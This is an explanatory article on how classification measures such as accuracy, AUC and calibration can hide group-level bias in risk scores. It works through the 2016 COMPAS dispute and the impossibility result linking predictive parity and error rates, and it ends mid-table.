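# Why high classification scores can hide bias: how machine learning research evaluates models for sensitive decisions

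## What a classification score measures and what it averages over

Courts, hospitals and lenders use statistical models to sort people by risk. A model might predict which defendants will be rearrested before trial, or which patients will have a heart attack within ten years. Its developers fit it to records of past cases, then test it on other cases with known outcomes. They usually report the result as a single number, such as the share of people it classified correctly. That number averages over everyone in the test, so a model can score well even if most of its mistakes fall on one group, such as one race or age band.

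Much of the research concerns recidivism, or reoffending, which researchers measure by a new arrest, charge or conviction within a set period. They train the model to predict this recorded outcome, called the *label*, and score its predictions against it, so a wrongful arrest counts as reoffending and an unreported crime does not. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who have the outcome according to the label.

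Most such models first produce a risk score, such as a probability between 0 and 1 or a grade from 1 to 10, as with COMPAS, a commercial tool for US courts. An official or developer then picks a *threshold*, and everyone who scores above it counts as high risk. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) uses a four-cell table to compare the two risk classes with the two possible outcomes, the usual starting point for measuring errors.

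### The table of predictions and outcomes

Suppose that a model classifies 1,000 people, of whom 300 go on to reoffend.

| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 650 (true negatives) | 50 (false positives) | 700 |
| Reoffended | 150 (false negatives) | 150 (true positives) | 300 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly (650 plus 150 out of 1,000, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share flagged as high risk among people who did not reoffend (50 out of 700, or 7%). The *false negative rate* is the share rated low risk among people who did reoffend (150 out of 300, or 50%). *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share who reoffended among people flagged as high risk (150 out of 200, or 75%). Medical papers often report *sensitivity*, also called the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative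 rate, and *specificity*, which is one minus the false positive rate.

These measures have different denominators, so they matter to different people. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has most reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that the model flags someone like him. A judge looking at a high-risk rating wants to know the PPV, the chance that the rating is correct.

### Accuracy as an average over people

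Accuracy counts the model as right or wrong once for each person. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) separates measures of this kind, which have a value for each person, from measures that need pairs of people. When a measure has a value for each person, its overall value is the average of the group values, weighted by group size. If a model is right about 95% of a group of 900 and 55% of a group of 100, it is right about 855 plus 55 people, and its overall accuracy is 91%. The model does little better than a coin toss on the smaller group, which makes up a tenth of the people but has half of the mistakes, 45 out of 90. If the smaller group made up only 10 of the 1,000 people, overall accuracy would rise to 94.6%, although the model would be no more accurate for either group.

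Comparing accuracy group by group would expose that case, but it can miss another. For example, the 1,000 people in the table above might be one group, and a second group might have the same size and the same number of reoffenders, but with the counts of the two types of error swapped.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| People flagged as high risk | 200 | 400 |
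| False positives | 50 | 150 |
| False negatives | 150 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 7% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 17% |
| PPV | 75% | 63% |

If a high-risk rating leads to detention, the second group has three times as many people in jail who would not have reoffended, and the first group has three times as many reoffenders who go free. Both groups have a base rate of 30%, so base rates cannot explain the gap. Accuracy does not reflect the gap because it counts a false positive and a false negative as one error each.

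Error rates differ between groups in real systems. Alsayed (2026), in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, reports a system with an overall accuracy of 75.47%, a false positive rate of 28% and a false negative rate of 21%. The false positive rate ranged from 20% to 35% across racial groups, and the false negative rate ranged from 11% to 50% across age groups. Some of the difference between the best and worst groups can be noise, since small groups give unstable rates, but a reader who saw only the overall accuracy would not know to check for these differences.

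Accuracy also overstates how well a model performs when the outcome is rare. If 4% of people reoffend, a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is 96% accurate, even though its false negative rate is 100%. Rare outcomes are common in medicine. Of the 554,675 patients followed for cardiovascular disease in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), 1.8% had the outcome, so a rule that predicted "no" for every patient would have been 98.2% accurate.

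Because accuracy depends on the base rate, it can also differ between groups for which the model has the same error rates. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, accuracy is 87% where the base rate is 10% and 75% where it is 50%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on the base rate, so *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), which tests a model for spotting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, plots accuracy separately from them.

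### Measures of the score itself

All the figures so far depend on where the threshold lies. Researchers most often use the *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Giving everyone the same score doesn't produce a high AUC even when the outcome is rare, because every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5.

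AUC does not depend on a single threshold because it averages over all of them. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, proves that AUC equals one half plus the average gap between the true and false positive rates, where acting on the top 10% of people counts as much as acting on the top 20%, the top 90% and so on. Nobody would use most of those thresholds. In his example, two models rank ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72. A lender with money for three loans approves the top three applicants. Two of model A's top three would repay, compared with all three of model B's. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better further down the list, where the lender rejects them anyway.

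Comparing one model's AUC across two groups has the same problem. Baranovski points out, with pretrial detention in mind, that a rule such as "detain everyone with a score above 7" applies one threshold to both groups but detains a different share of each, while each group's AUC weights thresholds according to where that group's own scores lie. Two groups can therefore have similar AUCs but quite different error rates at the threshold in use. The X-ray study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, supports this. In one set of 15 subgroups, sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining patients in 7 subgroups and specificity in 10, yet the study reports only one significant difference in AUC across all its experiments.

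AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it would not change if every probability were halved. A score is *calibrated* if each value matches how often the outcome occurs among people given that value. For example, about 30% of people given a risk of 30% have the outcome. A score can be calibrated for a whole population but not for groups within it. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) gives the example of a score of 0.8 that corresponds to an 80% success rate for women but a different rate for men. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures this as the difference in outcome rates between two groups of people with the same score.

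The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the person reoffends and 0.64 if not. The measure responds both to calibration and to how well the score separates people, and a standard decomposition keeps the two apart:

Brier score = (average squared gap between the forecast and the true outcome rate at that score) + (variance of the outcomes) − (variance of the true outcome rates across scores)

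The first term is zero for a calibrated score. The last term is larger when the score separates people into sets whose outcome rates differ more. Each person contributes one squared error, so the overall Brier score, like accuracy, is the average of the group values weighted by group size.

### A score that encodes only group membership

A small example shows how much these measures can hide, even when used together. Groups A and B each have 100 people, and 20 people in group A and 60 in group B reoffend. A model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.2 and everyone in group B a score of 0.6, using no information about any individual except group membership.

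The score is perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each group, since 20% of the people at 0.2 reoffend and 60% of the people at 0.6 do. With a threshold of 0.5, the model rates everyone in group A low risk, which is correct for 80 people, and everyone in group B high risk, which is correct for 60. Its accuracy is therefore 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.24 from assigning everyone the overall base rate of 40%.

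For the AUC, pair each of the 80 people who reoffended with each of the 120 who did not, which makes 9,600 pairs.

| Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Pairs | Scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B (60) | Group A (80) | 4,800 | 0.6 against 0.2, right order | 4,800 |
| Group A (20) | Group B (40) | 800 | 0.2 against 0.6, wrong order | 0 |
| Group A (20) | Group A (80) | 1,600 | tie | 800 |
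| Group B (60) | Group B (40) | 2,400 | tie | 1,200 |
| Total | | 9,600 | | 6,800 |

The AUC is 6,800 divided by 9,600, or 0.71. Within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUC there is 0.5, no better than chance. At the threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 0% in group A and 100% in group B, because the model flags all 40 people in group B who would not have reoffended. It also misses all 20 reoffenders in group A. The pooled error rates, 33% for false positives and 25% for false negatives, do not match the rates in either group.

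Unlike accuracy, the AUC for a whole population is not a weighted average of the AUCs within each group, because AUC compares people in pairs and many pairs contain people from two different groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, write the pooled AUC as a sum over every combination of groups, each weighted by its share of the pairs. They present the decomposition as the first of its kind, though Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, had already published an equivalent one. In the example, the AUC is 0.5 within each group but 0.71 overall, and the entire difference comes from the 5,600 cross-group pairs among the 9,600 total.

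A pooled AUC is therefore specific to one mix of groups. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) base their analysis on this point in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* If the test set held 180 people from group A and 20 from group B, with the same base rates and scores, the AUC would drop from 0.71 to 0.60 and accuracy would rise from 70% to 78%, even though the model had not changed. Movahhedrad and colleagues also construct the reverse case, a score that ranks people perfectly within each group but places one whole group above the other. With two groups of equal size and a base rate of one half in each, the pooled AUC is only 0.75.

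The same pattern appears outside criminal justice. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) includes a synthetic map on which a predictor has an AUC of 0.67 overall but 0.48 and 0.51 in the two halves. In the paper's milder example from real data, distance to the nearest geological fault predicts the location of gold deposits with an AUC of 0.89 over a whole region but only 0.66 within 5 km of a fault. Including more empty ground far from faults raises the AUC because that ground is easy to tell from a gold deposit.

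Few developers would deliberately give everyone in a group the same score, but lenders have used cruder forms of the practice. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) compare it to redlining, the illegal refusal of loans by district. A bank could estimate risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants within a neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores would be calibrated for both groups, and the bank could use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. An inexperienced designer can produce the same result unintentionally by leaving out important predictors.

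A score can also lose information about only one group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender whose calibrated score is always exactly right about one population and is 0.5 for every member of another. If the lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, it accepts everyone in the first population who would repay and nobody in the second, even though half of them would repay.

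These cases limit what we can infer about an individual from a calibrated score. In group B of the worked example, a first offender and a man with ten convictions would both score 0.6. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) similarly argues that, even with calibration within groups, a score of 8 need not mean the same thing for two people, because calibration guarantees only averages over whichever groups the analyst chose.

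Computing the AUC within each group exposes the problem in the worked example, but it can still miss bias because it doesn't compare people across groups. For a heart-disease score that Kallus and Zhou fitted to data from the Framingham study, the AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. Yet the chance that a man with the disease outscored a woman without it was 0.795, while the chance that a woman with the disease outscored a man without it was 0.737. If doctors treat patients in order of score, this difference puts women with the disease at a disadvantage.

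Wang and colleagues propose one figure per group that covers every pair with at least one member in the group. For PREVENT, a published formula for cardiovascular risk, the ordinary within-group AUCs were close together, at 0.772 for Black, 0.773 for White and 0.785 for Asian patients. The new figure was much lower for Asian patients (0.710) than for Black (0.790) or White patients (0.789), which suggests a disadvantage that the within-group AUCs do not show. However, a closely related measure on the same data, based on whether the patient with the earlier event had the higher score, was highest for Asian patients, at 0.840 compared with 0.765 for Black and 0.767 for White patients. Cross-group figures also depend on how risk is spread within each group, so a low value alone does not show that the model is at fault.

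### Disaggregated evaluation and the meaning of "bias"

*Disaggregated evaluation* means computing a model's performance separately for each group instead of once for everyone. A group may be defined by one attribute or, in the case of an *intersectional subgroup* such as darker-skinned women, by two or more. The results depend on the choice of measure as much as on the choice of groups. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing procedure for clinical risk models, includes the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between two groups, the gap in their within-group AUCs, and the calibration error in each group. For the score that encodes only group membership, the AUC gap and both calibration errors would be zero, but the gap in error rates would be 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

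"Bias" here means that groups have different false positive or false negative rates, or that the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in different groups. A model can have one kind of bias without the other, as the model in the worked example does. How far a model can avoid both became the central question in the argument over COMPAS.

A model that is biased in this sense is not necessarily unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that performs as well as possible for every subgroup will generally not perform equally well for all of them, because the data differ between subgroups. A higher false positive rate may come from a careless design, a skewed label, or a group in which more people are close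 to the threshold. To decide whether it is unjust, we need to know its cause and how a high-risk rating affects the person who receives it.

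## Risk scores judged by predictive accuracy, and the COMPAS dispute of 2016

Prison officials were predicting reoffending long before COMPAS. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and recorded 21 facts from their files, including the type of offence, the work record and the father's nationality. He gave each man a point for every fact that placed him in a group that broke parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5% broke parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. Howard Borden published a similar study of New Jersey parolees the same year.

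Burgess's evidence was a failure rate that rose steadily as the points fell. Researchers were still offering the same kind of evidence eighty years later. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) cites a scale for defendants awaiting trial in Virginia. Of those who scored zero, 8% missed court or had a new arrest, compared with 62% of those who scored seven.

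Gradients are hard to compare between tools because they depend on how many bands the developer uses and how many people fail overall. The AUC needs no bands and does not depend on the base rate. Psychologists who study violence began using it in the 1990s for those reasons, and companies that sell risk tools followed. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), from the tool's maker, Northpointe, calls the AUC "the most widely used measure of predictive accuracy in criminal justice". It lists AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 from seven studies in Michigan, New York and California, and describes values from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong. Once a tool had an AUC in that range, people who argued over where to set the threshold tended not to question the tool itself.

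### Early tests of COMPAS by race

Evaluators did look at race before 2016. In *The LSI-R and the Compas* (2008), Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues followed people for a year after their release from New Jersey prisons and found that the validity of both COMPAS and a rival tool, the LSI-R, was inconsistent across racial and ethnic groups. Northpointe dismisses the study in its guide because it had outcomes for only 276 people and only one of the white subjects had reoffended. The objection is sound, because with one reoffender the AUC for white subjects depends entirely on where that person ranks.

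In *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System*, Northpointe's Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret (2009) tested the tool on 2,328 people entering probation or awaiting sentence. They reported AUCs from 0.66 to 0.80 across several subpopulations and three outcomes, with most above 0.70. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, report that Northpointe found a concordance of 69% for white people and 67% for Black people. Concordance is a version of the AUC that also takes into account when people reoffend.

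Blomberg and colleagues worked for the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, where the later dispute arose. They followed 5,575 people whom the county had assessed with COMPAS in 2009 and released from jail before trial. The table shows the share who were arrested again within 12 months.

| COMPAS rating | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 18.8% | 18.2% | 13.0% |
| Medium risk | 38.7% | 38.9% | 29.8% |
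| High risk | 58.5% | 62.7% | 46.7% |

Black and white defendants with the same rating were rearrested at nearly the same rate. Hispanic defendants had lower rates, but the group was small, with fewer than 30 people rated high risk, and Blomberg and colleagues concluded that there was no demonstrable pattern by race. Rates differed more by sex. Among people rated medium risk, 19.6% of women were rearrested within the year, compared with 42.2% of men.

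All these figures give the share of people with a particular rating who went on to reoffend, so none of them is a false positive rate. Larson and colleagues found one small earlier study that calculated this rate by race. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army examined the LSI-R scores of 532 men in a work-release programme and found that the tool wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white and 25% of Hispanic men. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 US risk tools in 2013, told the journalists that she could not find any substantial set of US studies on whether risk scores were racially biased.

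### ProPublica's analysis

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS. It opened with two petty thefts in Florida. COMPAS gave a risk score of 8 out of 10 to an 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter and had a juvenile record of misdemeanours. It gave a 3 to a 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools worth about the same amount and had convictions for armed robbery. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for a warehouse break-in. Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the case against COMPAS rests on the statistics that Larson and colleagues published alongside the article.

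COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that combines official records with a defendant's answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Race is not an input. It produces separate scores for general recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. Each score ranks the defendant from 1 to 10 within a reference group of offenders. A score of 4 means that about 60% of the reference group scored higher, not that the defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

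Larson and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They then matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly checked cases. They counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

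To calculate error rates, the journalists removed people with less than two years of follow-up, which left 7,214. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) documents a mistake in this step, and arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. The journalists treated every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending because Northpointe wrote in its guidance that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies than low scores".

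The first four rows below are the published counts. The base rates and accuracies follow from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
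| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high score. There were 805 such Black defendants, and there would have been about 421 at the white false positive rate. The opposite error was more common for white defendants, since nearly half of those who reoffended had a low score, compared with just over a quarter of the Black defendants who reoffended.

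Larson and colleagues wrote that COMPAS "correctly predicted recidivism" at roughly the same rate for both groups, 63% for Black and 59% for white defendants. Those figures are PPVs, which leave out everyone with a low score. Accuracy, which includes them, is 64% for Black and 67% for white defendants. Which group has the higher figure therefore depends on the measure, though the gap is small on both.

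Angwin and colleagues make the same mistake in their well-known line that the score was "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip". That line is based on the overall PPV of 61%. A coin flip would flag people at random, and 45% of those people would reoffend, because that was the base rate, so 61% should be compared with 45%. Similarly, only 20% of the people flagged as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years, but the base rate in that sample was 11%, so the flag carried some information even though four out of five flags were wrong.

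The racial gap also appeared in the violence score. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38% and 63%. In the general reoffending score, the gap remained when the journalists counted only high scores (8 or more), rather than medium and high scores, as predictions of reoffending. The false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a ratio of about three to one.

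Comparing how well the scores ranked defendants within each racial group would not have revealed any of this. In the journalists' own analysis, concordance, which measures ranking ability, was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%).

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered in July 2016 with *COMPAS Risk Scales*, a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. Dieterich and Brennan had also worked on the 2009 validation. The three argued that a fair tool should have both "accuracy equity" and predictive parity. Accuracy equity means that the score separates reoffenders from others equally well in both groups, as measured by the AUC, and predictive parity means that the groups have an equal PPV. They found that COMPAS met both criteria on ProPublica's data.

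ProPublica's own counts support most of the second claim. Among people with medium or high scores, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. Among those with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. If anything, a given rating slightly understated the risk of rearrest for Black defendants.

The company mainly argued that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. A score that tracks risk will put more members of the group with the higher base rate above any given cutoff, and some of them will not reoffend. Dieterich and colleagues also argued that an official using a score cannot know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the relevant error is the share of high ratings that prove wrong.

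Both sides could describe their figure as the share of people "labelled higher risk who did not reoffend", but they used different denominators. ProPublica divided the 805 Black false positives by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe divided the same 805 people by the 2,174 Black defendants with medium or high scores, which gives 37%. The 349 white false positives make up 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and 41% of those with medium or high scores. The rate is therefore higher for Black defendants with ProPublica's denominator and higher for white defendants with Northpointe's.

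Northpointe had a good answer to the claim that its scores exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, because Black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates. But similar AUCs were a weak defence against the criticism of unequal error rates, since the AUC does not reflect the threshold that determines those rates. Differing base rates may explain the pattern of errors, but the ratings of the 805 people affected still counted against them when the county decided whom to release. Chouldechova and other researchers soon proved that no imperfect tool can satisfy both sides' criteria when base rates differ.

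### The objections of Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp

In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second reply, from outside the company, titled *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed data on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. They wrote that they were not advocating COMPAS or endorsing risk assessment at sentencing. They worried that a faulty study would discredit risk tools in general, which they saw as a way to reduce imprisonment.

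They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. On that definition, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, and a higher average score for one group proves nothing by itself. The AUC was 0.69 for white and 0.70 for Black defendants. Reoffending rates at each risk level were also close:

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
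|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29% | 53% | 73% |
| Black | 35% | 56% | 75% |

Flores and colleagues then used regression to predict reoffending. With only age, sex and race in the model, the odds of reoffending were 45% higher for Black than for white defendants. After they added the COMPAS score, the difference fell to 9% and was no longer statistically significant. The slope of the relationship between score and reoffending also did not differ between the two groups. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race.

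They also objected to how ProPublica calculated its error rates. COMPAS has three risk levels, and they thought it was wrong to reduce these to a yes-or-no prediction, or at least to do so with only one cutoff. They recommended trying both possible cutoffs and published the results.

| Scores counted as high risk | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, white |
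|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| 8 or more | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% |

Flores and colleagues described this as "a somewhat different pattern of results", because the higher cut produces far fewer false positives. But their own table supports ProPublica's central finding, since the racial gap appears at both cuts. At the higher cut, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the groups grows from about 2:1 to about 3:1.

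They also objected that ProPublica tested the recidivism scales on defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole. Northpointe's guide gives this objection some support, since its example of pretrial use mentions only the scale for failure to appear. But Broward County was using the recidivism scales before trial, so ProPublica tested them on people who had received these scores. If the scales were unsuitable for those defendants, the county's use of them was also a problem.

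### The regression on race

Angwin and colleagues also wrote in ProPublica that they had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, later reoffending, age and sex, a claim that is weaker than their findings on error rates. After this adjustment, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score for general recidivism, and 77% more likely for violent recidivism.

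The 45% comes from a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The model predicts whether a person received a medium or high score (5 or more) from race, sex, three age bands, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Based on the published coefficients, a man between 25 and 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later reoffending has a predicted chance of a medium or high score of about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. The second figure is 45% larger than the first. This ratio applies only to that type of defendant. With five prior offences, the chances are about 45% and 57%, so the Black defendant is 26% more likely to get a medium or high score.

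Flores and colleagues objected to the regression because they saw no logic in using reoffending to predict a COMPAS score that was assigned earlier. This objection overlooks a reason to include the outcome, which is to compare people who had the same outcome, as a false positive rate does. Their own regression compares the outcomes of people who had the same score, which is closer to comparing PPVs. The two regressions therefore repeat the disagreement over the table, with more variables included.

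The more serious problem is the word "isolated", because the regression cannot fully adjust for risk. Of two people who did not reoffend, one might have had a 20% chance of reoffending and the other a 60% chance, and adjusting for a yes-or-no outcome does not remove that difference. The regression also uses broad age bands and omits other information that COMPAS collects. If any of the missing factors are related to both race and risk, the coefficient for race will include their effects. The regression shows that Black defendants had higher scores than white defendants with similar records and outcomes, but not that race itself caused the difference.

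A separate analysis of how soon people reoffended gave ProPublica even weaker support. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. Larson and colleagues concluded that the score performed differently by race, although the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Flores and colleagues pointed out that even trivial differences can be significant in a sample of more than 10,000 people, so a difference that isn't significant is poor evidence of bias.

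### Later tests on the same data

ProPublica published its data, and other researchers have used it to test more than the original claim. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, applies several accuracy and fairness measures to COMPAS scores for Hispanic defendants, whom the early dispute had largely left out.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, tested whether COMPAS predicts any better than ordinary people. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of defendants that gave their sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Each participant predicted whether 50 defendants, from a random sample of 1,000, would reoffend, and learned after each answer whether it was right. The majority vote of 20 participants was correct for 67.0% of the defendants, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. When a second set of participants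 also saw each defendant's race, their majority vote was correct 66.5% of the time.

Dressel and Farid then fitted simple statistical models to the data. A logistic regression with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, was 66.8% accurate. Adding five more inputs did not improve its accuracy.

The company, by then called equivant, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, but equivant replied that most of those items measure a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not enter the risk score. The 2012 guide lists 25 items for the general recidivism scale. This correction makes the two-input model's success less surprising, but does not make COMPAS more accurate. Equivant also objected that the study had no external validation sample. This objection applies more to the statistical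 models, which were trained on some Broward County defendants and tested on others. COMPAS did not have that advantage, so a fairer test would use a county whose data was not used to develop either.

In 2025, Farič and Bratko repeated the exercise in *Machine bias* with 6,150 Black and white defendants. Ten times, they trained each model on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. Their models were logistic regressions with two or six inputs and a small decision tree that used only age and prior offences. The table combines their results with those from 2018.

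| Study | Method | Accuracy | False positive rate, Black / white | False negative rate, Black / white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | Lay people, race hidden | 67.0% | 37.1% / 27.2% | 29.2% / 40.3% |
| | Lay people, race shown | 66.5% | 40.0% / 26.2% | 30.1% / 42.1% |
| | COMPAS | 65.2% | 40.4% / 25.4% | 30.9% / 47.9% |
| | Regression, seven inputs | 66.6% | 42.9% / 25.3% | 24.2% / 47.3% |
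| | Regression, two inputs | 66.8% | 45.6% / 25.3% | 21.6% / 46.1% |
| Farič and Bratko | Regression, six inputs, no race | 67.2% | 29.0% / 15.1% | 36.7% / 61.7% |
| | The same, with race added | 67.1% | 31.1% / 15.2% | 34.5% / 61.4% |
| | Regression, two inputs | 66.5% | 31.1% / 16.5% | 35.4% / 60.6% |
| | Decision tree, two inputs | 66.8% | 35.2% / 20.1% | 31.3% / 51.0% |

The COMPAS rates here differ by up to five points from the ones ProPublica published, probably because they come from the sample of 1,000.

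Accuracy barely differs between rows. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right for 53% of the 6,150 defendants, and every method improves on that by about 12 to 14 points. Every method also has a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. Hiding race from the lay participants did not remove this pattern, nor did leaving race out of the regression.

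False positive and false negative rates vary much more than accuracy does. The seven-input regression from 2018 and the six-input regression from 2025 are both about 67% accurate, but the first wrongly flags 43% of Black defendants who do not reoffend, while the second wrongly flags 29%. The second also misses more reoffenders, including 62% of white reoffenders. A court comparing only their accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, even though the first would put many more people who would not reoffend at risk of detention and the second would release many more who would.

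Farič and Bratko conclude that COMPAS "may be wrongfully vilified", since much simpler methods make the same kinds of mistakes. They suggest that the common pattern comes from inequalities in arrests, sentencing and economic conditions. The results make it unlikely that a peculiarity of Northpointe's formula produced the racial gap, but they are less informative about what did. All the models were trained on the same county's arrest records, so their agreement does not distinguish differences in behaviour from differences in policing.

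## Why the same tool passed one fairness test and failed another, 2016 to 2018

By the end of 2016, several groups of researchers had independently explained why COMPAS could pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's. Chouldechova's explanation is the simplest. It uses only the four counts in the table of predictions and outcomes, so it applies to any tool that sorts people into high and low risk.

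### How the base rate ties PPV to the error rates

Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p, so pN people reoffend. The tool misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR) and flags the rest, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) true positives. The other (1 − p)N people do not reoffend. The tool wrongly flags a share of them equal to the false positive rate (FPR), which gives (1 − p)N × FPR false positives.

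The PPV fixes the ratio between these two numbers. If 75% of flagged people reoffend, there is one false positive for every three true positives. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Substituting the two counts and solving for the false positive rate gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the base rate was 30%, the PPV 75% and the false negative rate 50%. The identity gives a false positive rate of 0.43 × 0.33 × 0.5, or about 7%, which matches the direct count.

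If a tool has the same PPV and false negative rate in two groups, the second and third factors are the same for both. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have the higher false positive rate. Predictive parity and error-rate balance therefore cannot both hold when base rates differ.

A narrow exception is a PPV of 100%, which makes the second factor zero and so the false positive rate zero in both groups. Such a tool never flags anyone wrongly, but it could still miss half of the reoffenders in each group. With base rates of 20% and 60%, 11% of the low-rated people in the first group would then reoffend, compared with 43% in the second, so a low rating would mean something different in each group. When base rates differ, only perfect prediction makes both high and low ratings equally reliable across the groups while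 keeping the error rates equal.

Equal base rates remove the conflict between the two fairness tests, but a badly designed tool can still have different error rates for two groups with the same base rate.

### The COMPAS figures in the identity

The table splits each group's false positive rate into the three factors, using ProPublica's counts.

| | White | Black | Black divided by white |
|---|---|---|---|
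| Odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p) | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.63 |
| False positives per true positive, (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Share of reoffenders flagged, 1 − FNR | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% | 1.91 |

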